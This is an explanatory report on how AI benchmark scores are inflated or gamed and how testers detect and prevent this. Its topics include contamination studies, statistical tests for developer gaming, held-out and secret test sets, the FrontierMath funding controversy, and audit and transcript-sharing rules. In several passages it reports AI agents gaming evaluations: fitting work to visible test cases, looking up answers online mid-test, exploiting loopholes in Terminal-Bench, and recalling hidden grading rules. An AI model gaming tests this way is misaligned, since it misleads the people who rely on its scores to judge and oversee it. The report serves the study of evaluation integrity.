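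Accuracy probably dropped because the new photographs were harder, rather than because years of tuning had fitted the models to the old ImageNet photographs. The models' ranking hardly changed, and a one-point gap between two models on the old photographs grew to slightly more than a point on the new ones. If the later models had owed their gains to tuning, their lead should have shrunk. When the team used only new photographs that nearly all human raters had matched to their labels, the drop disappeared.

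Kaggle's competitions avoid this uncertainty about difficulty because the organiser randomly splits one pool of data into a public test set and a final one. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) found that in most competitions the two scores were close enough for chance to explain the difference. In those competitions, the rankings could therefore change only among entries that were nearly tied.

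These results are less reassuring about language models, which learn from web text that includes many copied test questions. In 2024 Zhang, Da and colleagues, mostly at Scale AI, had people write about 1,200 new school maths problems to match GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* describes the new test, GSM1k. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on it than on GSM8K (13 in the paper's first draft), and a few model families lost points at almost every size. The leading models lost little, so GSM8K was still a fair guide to the top of the field, but a drop of eight points can easily change the order of mid-ranked models. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's problems also tended to lose more, which suggests that memorisation caused part of the drop.

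*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar experiment from the same year. Researchers built a twin of a public question-answering benchmark and accepted it only after four statistical checks found no difference between the two. Some of the 20 models tested scored higher on the public version, by as much as 16 points. Because that is the largest gap among 20 models, it probably partly reflects bad luck on the twin.

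### The Rosetta Stone test

Few benchmarks have a second, equivalent set of questions to check scores against. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) looked for gaming without writing new questions. Its reasoning was that if developers train for the benchmarks they advertise, or publish only flattering results, their models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others.

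Their method gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. It then predicts

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit more able scores 73%. A computer looks for the values that best fit the known scores. The main analysis used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and found that the ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year.

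To test for gaming, Ho and colleagues labelled a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight large developers had ever published a score on it. GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified got this label, while WeirdML and SimpleBench did not. Benchmarks that no developer had publicised tended to be newer and harder, so the team kept only benchmarks created in 2024 or later. That left nine publicised benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unpublicised ones that had results for the most models.

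They estimated every model's ability twice, once from each group. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because each scale's zero point is arbitrary, so they added one benchmark, the anchor, to both groups and fixed its difficulty and slope. They repeated this with each benchmark as the anchor and averaged the results.

Models' estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks. For a model that scores 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, that is a difference of three percentage points. It also equals about two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year, although the paper gives a sixth of a year (two months). Both conversions are rough because the size of a unit depends on the anchor.

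The team then used a permutation test to check whether a gap this small could be due to chance. For each anchor, they ignored the labels, split the other benchmarks at random into two equal groups and measured the gap, repeating this 100 times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a gap at least as large as the real one, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so on average about one random split in five produced a gap at least as large. Ho and colleagues concluded that they had no statistically significant evidence of developers optimising for benchmarks or reporting scores strategically.

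### How gaming could escape the test

This conclusion depends on the test's power, its chance of detecting gaming that is really there. The paper doesn't report the power, but the p-values allow a rough estimate. If the gaps from random divisions follow a normal distribution, an average p-value of 0.22 implies a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test counted gaps in both directions or only one. The true gap would then have to be 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress, for the test to detect it four times out of five. The ten best models lay within about 0.2 units of one another, so the test could easily have missed enough gaming to reorder them.

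The method could miss gaming that raises all models' scores alike, even if the effect were much larger. Suppose gaming raises every model's score on every publicised benchmark by as much as 0.3 units of extra ability would. Both estimates use the same anchor scores, which fix the models' average ability, so the method treats the other publicised benchmarks as 0.3 units easier and finds no gap.

The test can also miss uneven gaming, because it averages over all models. If only half of the models get the extra 0.3 units, the benchmarks look about 0.15 units easier. The models that gamed then look too able and the rest look too weak, and the two errors roughly cancel in the average. In practice, few models have taken every benchmark, so some gaming would still show up. Calculating a separate gap for each developer would be more informative.

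Training for publicised benchmarks may also raise scores on the others, as Tmax's training in terminal tasks raised scores in mathematics. If the gain is real ability, there is less gaming, but a model may only have got better at satisfying automatic graders, which both groups of benchmarks use. The labels are also crude, because every developer is assumed to optimise for a benchmark once one developer has published a score on it, and a developer can train for a benchmark that it never mentions in public. Both errors shrink the measured gap.

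The choice of data made gaming harder to find as well. Ho and colleagues left out models that were heavily optimised for one benchmark, including the many special harnesses for SWE-bench Verified. That makes sense for measuring general ability, but it removes some of the likeliest cases. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own runs, which a developer's selective reporting can't affect. (Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, paid for the study and employs two of its five authors, though the code is public.)

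The paper gives better evidence that benchmark scores still reflect general ability. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, a single ability number for each model accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Some of the remaining variation depended on the developer. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. These differences could come from gaming, but they could equally come from a developer's choice to make its models good at programming.

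### Current models

Newer comparisons cover only a few models each, but they show large differences between developers. *MaxxBench*, a benchmark from October 2026, changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 programming tasks from DeepSWE and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats this comparison for two models. It also reports how four base models, including Baidu's ERNIE, score when the test items they recited are marked wrong. The table's figures for SWE-bench Pro's public and private problems come from Morph.

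| Model (developer) | Comparison | Original score | Second score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | DeepSWE tasks, original and changed | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | DeepSWE tasks, original and changed | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | SWE-bench Pro, public and private | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu) | 20 benchmarks, recited items marked wrong | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |
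| MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | 20 benchmarks, recited items marked wrong | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base (DeepSeek) | 20 benchmarks, recited items marked wrong | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |
| Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) | 20 benchmarks, recited items marked wrong | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |

The three kinds of gap aren't comparable, because the four base models weren't tested on fresh questions and the correction for recited items can overshoot. It surely did when it cut ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%. The differences between the four developers are more informative. The scores of DeepSeek's and Tencent's models barely fell after the correction, so a base model can score close to 80 on these benchmarks without much recitation.

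The changed DeepSWE tasks may be harder than the originals. Kimi's lead over DeepSeek shrank only from 8.0 points to 5.5, which could be due to chance with 89 tasks. The comparison doesn't include a model that had certainly never seen DeepSWE, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to difficulty.

Evidence from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, also suggests that Kimi K3.1 Pro learned from test material. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted Kimi to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. An automatic judge found hidden rules of this kind in Kimi's ordinary work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Schaeffer and Räuker, who first reported the problem, found that Kimi kept following such a rule after they changed the task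 to contradict it. A model might guess a standard vocal range, but a guess about what the task requires would not easily explain this result.

Muse Spark's ten-point gap is weaker evidence of gaming, because the private problems come from startups' code, which may be harder to work with than public projects. There was already a gap when SWE-bench Pro was new, with best scores of 23.3% on the public problems and 17.8% on the private ones. The gap has since shrunk from 24% to 16% of the public score.

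Open-weight models also appear further behind closed ones when the tests are private. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, using the same method as the Rosetta Stone paper. Between January and May 2026, the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on this index. Epoch warns that the true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder to public ones. In a comparison by type of benchmark, open models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight mostly private ones.

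Gaming may not explain all of that difference. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models on other companies' servers, where a faulty setup can lower the score. Public and private benchmarks also test partly different skills. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* also compares different skills. The model's coding scores were level with GPT-5.6's, while on the company's biology tests it did about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.6. A model can be better at programming than at biology without any gaming. Interconnects AI notes that open models are far behind on a few unusual benchmarks, such as WeirdML, but unexpectedly strong on many others.

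### When the ranking is right and the scores are wrong

Inflation reverses the order of two models only if the weaker one's gain exceeds the stronger one's by more than the stronger one's true lead. Suppose Heron would solve 78% of fresh office tasks and a rival 73%. If both gain 12 points on the public test, they score 90% and 85%. Both scores are too high, but the order and the 5-point lead are correct. With Heron's gain still at 12 points, the rival would have to gain more than 17 to overtake it.

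In *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), AI agents spend hours on engineering problems such as designing an aircraft. They can test their work on the cases they are given, and the benchmark then scores it on hidden ones. All 14 models did better on the visible cases, by 18 points on average. The gap was between 10 and 22 points for every model except Google's Gemini 4 Argon, where it was 35. Scoring by the visible cases would have moved Argon from eighth place to fifth. The gap arose because the agents fitted their work to the visible cases, not because developers gamed the benchmark, but gaming by developers could affect a ranking in the same way.

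Rankings also held up after Terminal-Bench was repaired, but they changed when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all models equal task-specific training. A ranking is therefore most trustworthy when leads are large and developers have prepared their models about equally.

Someone choosing between Heron and its rival mainly needs to know which ranks higher, but must also decide whether either model is good enough and how many people should check its work. At its public score of 90%, Heron would fail 100 of every 1,000 tasks, and at 78% it would fail 220. A company that hired checkers based on the public score would have fewer than half as many as it needs.

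Score inflation misleads a forecaster mainly when it grows, because constant inflation cancels out when one year's score is subtracted from the next. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's public problems rose by 57 points in eight months, according to OpenAI. If looking up answers added 14 points to the latest score, as Cursor's test suggests it did for Opus 4.8, and nothing to the first, about a quarter of the apparent progress came from looking up answers.

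Safety thresholds depend entirely on a model's score, not its rank. Suppose a company must add safeguards once its model can do half the tasks in a test of dangerous hacking skills. An inflated score would trigger the safeguards too early, which costs money but errs on the side of caution. Suppose instead that the company may release the model only if it refuses at least 95% of harmful requests. If its developers trained it on requests much like those in the test, it might refuse 97% of the test requests but only 88% of new ones. The company would then release a model that fails its own standard, even if the model refused more requests than any rival.

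## Tests of held-out and refreshed test sets

A held-out set consists of test items that developers can't see. If DeskTest's organisers write 500 new office tasks and keep them secret, Heron's maker can't put them in the training data or try twenty checkpoints on them and release the one that happens to score highest. Secrecy works well against both training on test items and tuning to them.

A secret test set does little about the other kinds of gaming. If the secret tasks have the same mix as the public ones, training Heron only on spreadsheets will inflate its score on both. A grader that checks only the number in a cell will still reward typed-in totals. And if the maker can withhold bad results, its launch table will be as selective as before.

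The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI shows how much developers can prepare for a test without seeing its items. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has a different rule, so it should be impossible to prepare for a particular one. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the winner of that year's competition solved 24% of the private puzzles and relied heavily on artificially generated training data. The rules allowed this, and the program may have learned something general. But if the generated puzzles resembled the real ones, the program was trained on the test task, and keeping the real puzzles secret can't prevent that.

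A better harness also raises scores on secret puzzles. A harness from the company Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

### The Ladder

Organisers often want to give developers some feedback from hidden items, but the majority-vote attack showed that ordinary scores can reveal the answers. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to limit what a developer can learn from scores. The organiser chooses a margin, then scores each submission on the hidden items and compares the result with the best score that developer has seen so far. If the new score is higher by more than the margin, the organiser shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise, the organiser shows the old score again.

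Suppose Heron's maker makes seven submissions to a hidden version of DeskTest, and the margin is one percentage point.

| Submission | Score on hidden tasks | Score needed | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4% | any | 70% |
| 2 | 70.8% | above 71% | 70% |
| 3 | 71.4% | above 71% | 71% |
| 4 | 71.8% | above 72% | 71% |
| 5 | 64.0% | above 72% | 71% |
| 6 | 72.6% | above 72% | 73% |
| 7 | 73.4% | above 74% | 73% |

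The fourth submission solves 39 more tasks than the fifth, but the maker sees 71% both times. The majority-vote attack depends on telling slightly lucky submissions from slightly unlucky ones, and the Ladder hides most of those differences. The score the maker sees can rise at most 100 times, however many submissions it sends.

Blum and Hardt proved that with a suitable margin, the error in the best score shown is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of hidden items. They also proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of (log(k)/n)^(1/2). With 10,000 items and 400 submissions, their full formula guarantees with 95% confidence that the score is within about 16 percentage points of the truth. That guarantee is loose, but it barely weakens as submissions accumulate, and is still about 19 points after a million. For a test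 of only 500 items, the guarantee is useless, at 44 points after 400 submissions.

The Ladder did much better in practice than these worst cases suggest. Under a version of the attack adapted to beat it, the score stayed within the error expected from luck alone. Blum and Hardt also reran a Kaggle competition with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, and the few changes in the top ten were not statistically significant.

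These experiments used a version that automatically sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. If two versions of Heron get different results on 50 of 500 tasks, the new one must be ahead by about 1.4 points, or seven tasks.

Few leaderboards for language models use the Ladder, for several reasons. It works only if the organiser controls every score, but developers can run a public benchmark themselves as often as they like. It also hides small improvements, which developers want to see and advertise. The simplest version assumes that each team has one account, so Baidu could have got around it with its 30 accounts on the ImageNet server. Blum and Hardt suggest comparing each submission with the scores already on the leaderboard instead, whoever submitted them. Serious overfitting was rare on Kaggle, where the method would have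 been most suitable, so organisers there had little reason to adopt it.

### Who can see the questions

Leaderboards more often protect their scores by controlling who sees the questions and when. ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. The private set determines the competition's results. Entrants submit their programs and never receive the puzzles. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't hand over their models, so the nonprofit ARC Prize tests them by sending the other set, called "semi-private", to the companies' servers.

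LiveCodeBench and LiveBench use recent questions to reduce the chance that a model has trained on them. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records their release dates, so that testers can count only problems newer than a model's training data. LiveBench regularly replaces questions with new ones based on recent material. A benchmark's makers can also commission new problems and keep them private, as Epoch AI did for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems.

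| Test set | Who can see the questions | Size | Cost | Known exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, private | A few trusted people | 120 puzzles | $0.20 per puzzle to run the 2025 winner | None known |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | ARC Prize and the companies whose servers it uses | 120 puzzles | Up to $10,000 per run | Possible leaks through those servers |
| LiveBench, LiveCodeBench | Anyone, once the questions are public | Only items newer than the model's training data count | A steady supply of new items | All older items |
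| FrontierMath, first version, main set | Epoch AI, the problems' authors and OpenAI | 290 private problems | $300 to $1,000 per problem to write | OpenAI has 237 of the solutions |

(The FrontierMath fee comes from a commenter who cited Epoch's job advertisements.)

Small test sets make small differences in score hard to interpret. If a model solves half of 120 puzzles, its score has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Sets renewed by date have the same weakness. If a contest supplies 40 new problems a month and a model's training data ends three months before the test, only 120 problems count. Renewing a set also doesn't stop a developer from training on thousands of older contest problems, and testers have to take the developer's word for when the training data ends.

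Epoch AI has tried another way of using dates, with a public set of 68 open maths problems. None had a known solution as of August 2026, so a model trained before then can't have memorised one. As solutions appear, Epoch can drop the problems that were solved before a given model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. Each time it drops problems, the comparison will rest on fewer of them.

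### Questions on a company's servers

Encryption protects a test question on its way to the company, but the company's computers must decrypt it before the model can process it. The company could then keep a copy in its logs, where an engineer could read it or from which it could end up in training data. The tester keeps the answer key, but the company could hire experts to solve the questions.

ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to retain any data. It also leaves web search off during tests, because a model's search queries could reveal the puzzles to other websites. It acknowledges that some leakage is possible, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. Outsiders can't verify that a company has deleted its copies, so the arrangement depends partly on trust. ARC Prize can remove the results of anyone who breaks the rules and ban them from future tests.

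ARC Prize also watches the gap between scores on the public and semi-private puzzles. A narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private puzzles have leaked, but the gap also narrows when models become very good at both sets. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, which leaves hardly any room for a gap. The starting gap was also hard to explain. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reported that the original benchmark's public test puzzles seemed easier than the private ones, and the possible reasons included small samples, contamination, overfitting and a real difference in difficulty.

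When outside teams submit programs for ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are within three points of each other. For a program that solves 50% of the puzzles, the standard error on the semi-private set alone is 4.6 points, so at least half of honest programs at that level would miss the three-point range by chance.

Testers can avoid the developer's servers if the model's weights are public. To protect the FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on servers belonging to the company Fireworks. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the model did equally well on public benchmarks there and on DeepSeek's own servers. But Fireworks' service failed so often that Epoch tested only 100 of the 290 problems, which made the standard error about 1.7 times as large.

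One simple precaution for questions already in circulation is a canary string, a long, random sequence of characters that benchmark makers put in every file of a benchmark. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. Outsiders can ask a model to complete the string, and if it succeeds, its training data almost certainly included the benchmark's files or a page that quoted the string. A model that fails may still have seen the questions, because people often copy them without the string. The rephrased GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data would not have carried one either.

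The other precaution is to encrypt the published files and post the password next to them. A person can open them in seconds, while a web crawler collects only unreadable characters. This prevents accidental training on the questions, but anyone who wants to train on them can still use the password, and anyone who has opened the files can post the contents elsewhere.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

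Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. The news site Ars Technica reported that its problems were unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25% of the problems, while most rival models solved about 2%. That day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

In January 2025 the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed out that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules, such as not discussing problems by email. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's funding or its access to the data until around o3's launch. He called the lack of openness a mistake. He also said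 OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions, and that the two organisations had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on them.

Epoch AI then published a fuller statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch also conceded that the contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for the work. It had told only some of them.

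Commenters on LessWrong doubted that a verbal promise was worth much, and some wanted it in writing. One of the mathematicians replied that a written promise would be little better, since nobody outside OpenAI could check it. Others pointed out that a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it, by testing many experimental versions of a model and keeping the changes that help. OpenAI's Nat McAleese denied that the company had let FrontierMath guide its work on o1 or o3 in any way. According to one commenter, the problem writing began only around September 2024, which left little time before o3's announcement in December. This timing makes the denial more believable, but the same argument doesn't apply to later models.

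Branford and Kraft write that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. This is a fair criticism of the secrecy. Readers thought no company had seen FrontierMath, but one had, and it held the record. But the deal doesn't show that o3's score was false.

Epoch planned to use a held-out set as a safeguard, but its first descriptions of the set were confusing. Besiroglu wrote as though it already existed, while Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said the team was still developing it. The Decoder quotes Glazer as saying he believed OpenAI's reporting was accurate but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out set. According to the later, fuller statement, OpenAI would receive the text of the 50 held-out problems but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that the model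 would no longer be tested on problems nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance.

Romer had a point, because a company that knows the questions can train on similar ones or pay mathematicians to solve them. Withholding the solutions still helps, because the company can't simply copy them into its training data. It also can't score its own experiments on those problems without first working out the answers, which is a real obstacle when the problems take specialists hours or days.

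### Two scores for o3

Epoch published its own test of o3 on April 18, 2025, two days after OpenAI released the model, and o3 solved about 10% of the problems. The smaller o3-mini showed a similar difference, and so did o3 on the first version of ARC-AGI.

| Model and benchmark | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| o3, FrontierMath | over 25% (OpenAI) | about 10% (Epoch) |
| o3-mini, FrontierMath | 32% (OpenAI) | 11% (Epoch) |
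| o3, ARC-AGI-1 semi-private set | 76% and 88% (preview version) | 53% (released version, medium setting) |

Epoch offered three innocent explanations for the FrontierMath differences. OpenAI may have used a better harness, it may have let the model compute for longer, and it tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. The change of problems can't account for the whole difference. In Epoch's test, o3 solved about 29 of the 290 problems. Even if all 29 had been among OpenAI's 180, o3 would have scored only 16% on that set.

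More computing time almost certainly contributed. Gülen (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, attributed the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings", and that OpenAI had also published a lower figure that matched Epoch's. Glazer wrote in a comment on LessWrong that Epoch didn't know how OpenAI got the higher scores, but was fairly sure that no member of the public could get that performance from the models.

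The model had changed as well. ARC Prize, quoted by Business Ghana, said the released o3 was "a different model", tuned for chat and products, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested in December. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had optimised the released version for speed and real-world use. The ARC-AGI scores in the table fit this account. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the preview version's 88% cost an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. That is twice ARC Prize's present limit of $10,000 for a whole run.

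Given these explanations, we don't need to suppose that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. The 25% still isn't a good guide for customers, who got a different model with less computing time. People remembered that figure, although OpenAI also disclosed the lower one.

### What the held-out problems showed

Epoch's retest couldn't settle whether OpenAI had trained on the problems, because OpenAI had access to most of the problems in that test too. It is more useful to compare problems whose solutions OpenAI has with problems whose solutions it doesn't have. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has the text of all 290 private problems in the main set (Tiers 1 to 3) and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, a later and harder set, OpenAI has the text and solutions of 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch withholds both for the other 20.

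The table combines those results with those from two earlier Epoch AI reports, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The figures for GPT-5 Pro count problems it solved in at least one of two runs.

| Model | Set | Solved, OpenAI has solutions | Solved, solutions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
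| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |

If OpenAI's models had memorised solutions, they should score higher on the problems whose solutions the company has. In Tier 4, all three models scored lower on those problems than on the others. Epoch concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro's result gave no evidence of overfitting. In the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, but Epoch found neither this gap nor the model's Tier 4 gap statistically significant.

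This is the most direct test of whether access to a private set inflated scores, and it is reassuring but weak. With 237 problems in one group and 53 in the other, the score gap in the main set has a standard error of about 7.6 points. Access to the solutions would have to add about 21 points for a single test of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The Tier 4 results also aren't three independent confirmations, because they all use the same 20 withheld problems, which may be easier than the others. Testing a rival's model on both groups of problems would show how much they differ in difficulty, because no rival had the solutions to either group.

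Testing has made the withheld problems less secret. Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after technical difficulties with its usual method, so the text of those 20 problems has passed through OpenAI's servers, though that doesn't mean anyone at OpenAI looked at them.

### Errors that outsiders could not find

Since 2025 Epoch has become much more open about its funding. When reporting new records, it has stated exactly which problems OpenAI has, and it disclosed that xAI paid for a test of Grok 4. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath.

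When FrontierMath launched, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* put the known, uncorrected errors at 2%. In May 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected version, released that June after human checks. Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the original 350. The corrections raised scores, but according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the models' ranking stayed broadly similar.

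Secrecy probably helped the errors survive. Public benchmarks have serious faults too, as the audits of SWE-bench found, but any user who thinks a correct answer was marked wrong can check the problem and complain. With FrontierMath, only Epoch, the problem authors and OpenAI could do that. Secret problems can also be easier than intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that made much of the work unnecessary. The problem's author hadn't known about the paper.

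OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on Tier 4. The corrected version has 41 private problems, and 40 correct answers would round to 98%. If OpenAI calculated the figure this way, Astra missed at most one of the problems that Epoch had withheld, and access to the other solutions can't explain that. Such a score would have been suspicious on the uncorrected version, because a model that reproduces the mistakes in an answer key has probably seen the key.

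## Outside audits and disclosure rules

Keeping test questions secret stops a developer from training on them, but outsiders still can't see what the developer did with its own data, test runs and harness. Someone outside the company has to examine its records to find out.

### What an auditor would need

Different kinds of gaming leave evidence in different records.

| Practice | Records an auditor needs | What outsiders usually get |
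|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The model's answers and the grader's output for every task | Full records on some leaderboards, otherwise only the score |
| Training on test items | All training data, in searchable form | The data of a few open models, such as Olmo 3 |
| Training on the test task | The list of RL tasks, the orders to suppliers and the amount of training on each kind of task | Almost nothing |
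| Selective reporting | A dated log of every version, setting and test run | Almost nothing, though leaderboard organisers can count entries on their own servers |
| Answers or extra time in the harness | The harness's code and settings, and transcripts of all attempts | Transcripts on some leaderboards |

Suppose an auditor could see everything at Heron's maker. A search of the training data would turn up any DeskTest tasks, provided the auditor also looked for paraphrases, which most filters miss. The list of RL tasks would show 3,000 spreadsheet exercises and nothing on email or calendars. The auditor couldn't tell from the list why the maker chose these exercises, but might find out from the maker's orders to its supplier, for example if somebody had sent the supplier DeskTest tasks to copy. To estimate how many points this training added to Heron's score, the auditor would still have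 to test Heron on new office tasks.

Selective reporting is easy to hide from anyone who sees only the official run. If Heron has an even chance of solving each of DeskTest's 500 tasks, and its maker runs the whole test five times and submits the best result, the score will be about 2.6 percentage points too high on average. Every transcript the maker hands over will be genuine, so the auditor would need a log of all the runs, and should compare it with the bills for computing time in case some runs are missing.

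### Terminal-Bench's rules

After several teams cheated, Terminal-Bench's maintainers tightened the rules for their 2.0 leaderboard in 2026. Teams must now supply a full step-by-step record of every attempt that passed, and an AI judge reviews each one. If the model exploited a loophole, for instance by finding a solution online, that attempt scores zero. Teams can contest the judge's findings, and the maintainers promised to publish the judge so teams can check their entries before submitting.

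The penalty is harsher when the developer is at fault. The maintainers define cheating as altering the benchmark to favour one's own agent, or giving the agent information about specific tasks. They immediately remove any entry that involved cheating and decide case by case whether the organisation may submit again.

They also named the teams involved. OpenBlock had changed the time limits in an entry to the benchmark's first version, and said it hadn't known this was cheating. It had also stored encrypted solutions inside its agent's program file, which is much harder to explain as an oversight. It later apologised publicly. QuantFlow's agent came with the folder of tests for each task. The company called this an accident, and the maintainers removed the entry but invited the company to resubmit. In several cases, the answers in ForgeCode's instruction files were solutions that its agent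 had downloaded from the internet. The maintainers list this as cheating, but they applied only the penalty for reward hacking, which is a score of zero on the affected attempts.

These rules deal well with answers in the harness and lookups during the test. They do much less about solutions memorised in training, because a model can write one down and the transcript will look like skilled work. Records of the passing attempts in one run also would not show that a team had run the test five times.

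### Sharing transcripts

CAISI, the US government body that searched its own test records for cheating, recommends that evaluators share their transcripts. The SWE-bench project already stores logs of entries to its leaderboard. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, these logs let people check how past entries were affected after they discovered that models could read later fixes in a project's history. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while it had been running the benchmark with access. It had found no clear rule on this in the benchmark's documentation, and it now runs coding tests entirely offline.

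Evaluators who keep their questions secret can share transcripts for a representative sample of tasks. If even a sample would reveal too much, CAISI suggests that they publish their settings and explain how they checked the transcripts for cheating.

Reading a handful of transcripts is unlikely to reveal rare cheating. If cheating occurs in one attempt in 1,000, about the rate at which CAISI found models looking up answers on SWE-bench Verified, a reader needs about 3,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. CAISI therefore uses several AI models as reviewers, gives them the intended solution and combines their verdicts. But if the reviewers wrongly flag 1% of honest attempts, they will raise about 30 false alarms in those 3,000 transcripts, alongside about three real cases. People still have to check the flags, and teams need a way to contest them. NIST (2025) warns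 that more capable models may find new ways to cheat, so this work may get harder.

### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra proposes a broader rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", in the same November 2026 article, which the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* has accepted for publication. Anyone who publishes a score would also have to state how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, any steps taken to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they would also report a separate score for that part.

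Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks, which now appear beside public ones in launch announcements. Anthropic, for example, reported Opus 4.7's result on an internal coding test and compared it only with its previous model's result. Cursor promoted Composer 2.5 with scores on its own benchmark, CursorBench.

Under the proposal, buyers would have learned much earlier about the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. But the trail mostly documents the benchmark, not the developer's conduct. Heron's maker could attach a complete trail to its DeskTest score even if it had trained Heron only on spreadsheets and picked the best of five runs. Adding the number of runs, the harness settings and a description of any training on similar tasks would help, although readers would have to trust the developer's account of these unless an auditor checked it.

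Publishing transcripts also has drawbacks. Transcripts contain the questions and often the answers, so they can end up in the next model's training data. If DeskTest's organisers published transcripts for 50 of their 500 tasks, they would have to treat those 50 as public from then on. CAISI suggests sharing solutions only on request or making them harder for automated programs to collect. Transcripts can also reveal how a company's harness works, and a competitor could train its own model on the successful attempts.

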